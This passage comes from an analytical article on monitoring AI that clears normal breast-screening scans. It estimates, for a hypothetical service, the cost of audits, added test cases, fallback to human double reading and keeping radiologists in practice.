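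The daily signals should be good at catching a shifted threshold. In the invented service, AI would clear about 64% of scans, and chance alone would move that share by only about two percentage points from week to week, so a sudden rise to 70% would stand out. But Kelly and colleagues found large weekly changes in the mix of women screened, so the limits would have to allow for those changes as well as chance.

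Cancer detection rates are much less useful for finding misses. The service would find about 730 cancers a year, give or take about 50 by chance. If AI missed twice as many cancers as before, the total would fall by only 35, which is within that range. Over a single month, misses would have to rise about sixfold to stand out from chance. Detection and recall rates can still reveal a serious failure, but they can't replace reading some of the cleared scans. Vara's announcements don't mention auditing cleared scans.

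Vara also offers ATMON to customers that don't use clearance. Radiologists at those sites still read every scan, so outside researchers could simulate a shift in the AI's threshold and count the cancers it would have cleared before ATMON intervened.

### When every scan needs a reader again

Vara compares its autonomous clearance to an aircraft's autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they need to take back control. In AITIC, radiologists using the AI strategy read 36% of scans, so taking back control and reading every scan would require about 2.75 times as many readings the next day. If each uncleared scan had only one reader, as Vara's certificate allows, returning to double reading would require about 5.5 times as many.

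With two readers per uncleared scan, the invented service would go from 1,400 readings a week to about 3,850, adding roughly 40 hours of work a week at 59 seconds per reading. If the service had kept 15 readers, each would need to read for nearly three more hours a week. Radiologists could probably manage this for a few weeks by postponing other work, but women with symptoms might then wait longer. Over a full year, each reader would need to read more than 13,000 scans.

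The service would also have to deal with scans that AI had already cleared. If a fault went unnoticed for a month, about 5,300 women would have received normal results that might be wrong. Having two people reread those scans would take another 10,600 readings.

A software fault that affects many sites is harder to handle than a problem at one. Vara's software is used for more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If AI cleared 57% of those scans, the share labelled normal by the software in PRAIM, and every site then had to return to double reading at once, the sites would need about 280,000 extra readings a month. Neighbouring services couldn't help, because they would have the same problem.

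As a stopgap, one person could read each scan. In the invented service, this would take only about 1.4 times as many readings as before the fault, but it would miss the extra cancers that a second reader finds. The service could also start with the cleared scans nearest the cut-off, if it still trusted the AI's ranking.

The added work would vary more between chest X-ray services. The AI in the NHS trial classified a fifth of X-rays as normal, so radiologists' work would increase by only a quarter if they read those too. At the Lithuanian clinic where AI reports 80% of occupational health X-rays, radiologists would have five times as many to read.

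Switching AI off is only safe if enough people can take over, so a screening programme could make a reserve of practised readers a condition of letting AI clear scans. Vara's announcements don't say who would do the extra reading, and Nash and colleagues don't propose a reserve. Kelly and colleagues come closest to requiring one, saying that a service using AI as its second reader must still be able to call on a human because AI can't process every case. In pathology, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends predefined limits for suspending an AI tool, a plan for going back to an earlier version, and checks before switching it on again.

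### What it costs to stay in practice

In the hypothetical service, clearance saves 127,200 of 200,000 readings a year. The table shows estimates of how many of those saved readings each measure would use up, counting every case as one ordinary reading.

| Measure | Extra readings a year | Share of saving |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read a random 5% of cleared scans | 6,360 | 5% |
| One known cancer added per 100 readings | 730 | 0.6% |
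| 120 test cases for each of 15 readers | 1,800 | 1.4% |
| Full double reading one day in ten | 12,720 | 10% |
| 5,000 archived normal scans for one trainee | 5,000 | 4% |
| At least 3,000 readings for each of 40 readers | 47,200 | 37% |

Nash and colleagues suggest leaving some normal chest X-rays in radiologists' worklists to help them stay calibrated. If the radiologists don't know which ones the AI had cleared, their readings can also serve as an audit. It's unclear how many normal scans readers need, or whether the easy ones help at all. At 5%, each of the 15 readers would see about 420 normal scans a year, compared with more than 3,000 before clearance.

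### False bombs and old cancers

Adding known abnormal cases has a long history in airport security. Real bombs almost never appear in baggage, so many airports use software that projects stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. Officers learn immediately whether they caught each one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, EU rules require officers who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

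The officers at one European airport caught 88% of these false threats. Officers judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. In a later experiment with 83 officers, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that removing one common flaw, poor alignment with the other objects, would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Flawed images therefore don't seem to inflate the scores much. These studies did not test whether practice with false threats makes officers better at finding real ones.

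A screening service could add complete old mammograms, so it would not have to project a tumour into an image of another woman's breast. The Boston experiment suggests this can be done without readers noticing. The service would have to give each added case a believable screening history and make sure nobody sent a recall letter for it.

One added cancer per 100 readings would give each of the 15 readers about 49 extra cancers a year, on top of about 100 real ones. Readers would get immediate feedback on what they missed, which screening rarely provides. But 49 cases are too few to judge a reader precisely. For a reader who caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* makes the same point about airport screeners and recommends combining results before judging anyone. The added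 cancers might also make readers slightly more willing to recall healthy women, because cancer would seem more common.

### Sixty test cases, twice a year

Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must already take part in PERFORMS, an external testing scheme. It has two test sets a year, each with 60 cases and a high share of difficult cancers (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*). The scheme produces results much faster than routine audit, which can take several years to collect enough screening results to judge a reader against national standards (*Look how far we have come*, an article on training readers).

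Test scores reflect real performance only loosely. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, divided 447 readers into four groups by their cancer detection and recall rates in practice. Readers who found more cancers tended to have better PERFORMS scores than those who found few and recalled many, but the published statistics imply that the grouping accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. A fall in the average score across a whole service would therefore be more informative than a single reader's bad result.

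It's less certain that the tests improve reading. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers who had started using test sets. Readers with higher sensitivity on the tests had larger gains in cancer detection at work (a correlation of 0.69), but those with higher specificity tended to have smaller gains. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from readers becoming more willing to recall women.

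Sechopoulos and colleagues developed a method that could show whether clearance changes readers' ability or only their willingness to recall. During their normal work in the Dutch screening programme, 21 radiologists recorded 42,215 ratings of how suspicious mammograms looked by swiping across a tablet. In a pilot session, this slowed reading by about 8%. A service could collect ratings before clearance begins and again a year later, then compare them for the kinds of scan that AI leaves to radiologists. It could complete the comparison only after the interval cancers were known.

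### Days without AI

Full reading on randomly chosen days would combine several of these measures. Readers would see the easy normal scans again, practise without the AI's marks, and check scans that AI would otherwise have cleared. They would also search an ordinary list, where cancer is rare but much more common than among cleared scans. If one day in ten were chosen, readers would check about 6,400 otherwise cleared scans a year. That is twice as many as in the 5% audit, but still too few to detect a doubling of misses reliably within a year.

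Reading without AI could harm the women screened on those days, since the AI strategy in AITIC found about one more cancer per 1,000 women. To avoid this, readers could record their own decision, then look at the AI's output before making the decision final. They would still practise searching unaided, and would see from any disagreements what they or the AI had missed.

There seems to be no direct evidence that days of unaided practice preserve skill. The recovery of the three radiologists in the lung nodule study suggests that unaided practice can restore careful searching, but it doesn't show whether one day in ten would be enough.

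The service could also use these days to keep a reserve of readers in practice, by inviting people who had mostly moved to other work. They would then have some recent experience if a fault required everyone to return to reading. At one day in ten, 25 such readers could do all 20,000 readings, or 800 each. That is far below the English minimum of 5,000 a year, so the programme would need a separate rule for them.

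Maintaining skill through minimum reading volumes can use up much or all of the saving from AI clearance. The Dutch programme requires each reader to do more than 3,000 readings a year. If the invented service kept all 40 readers, bringing each up to 3,000 would use up 37% of the saving, and bringing each up to England's 5,000 would use up all of it. The evidence on reading volume suggests the extra readings would mainly reduce false alarms and do little to help readers find more cancers.

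Trainees need to read more normal scans than established readers do. Nash and colleagues propose that trainees write second reports on cleared scans. These reports could add to the audit, but an experienced reader would have to check at least the scans that trainees call abnormal. Each trainee who read 5,000 archived mammograms would use up about 4% of the saving, not counting the supervisor's time.
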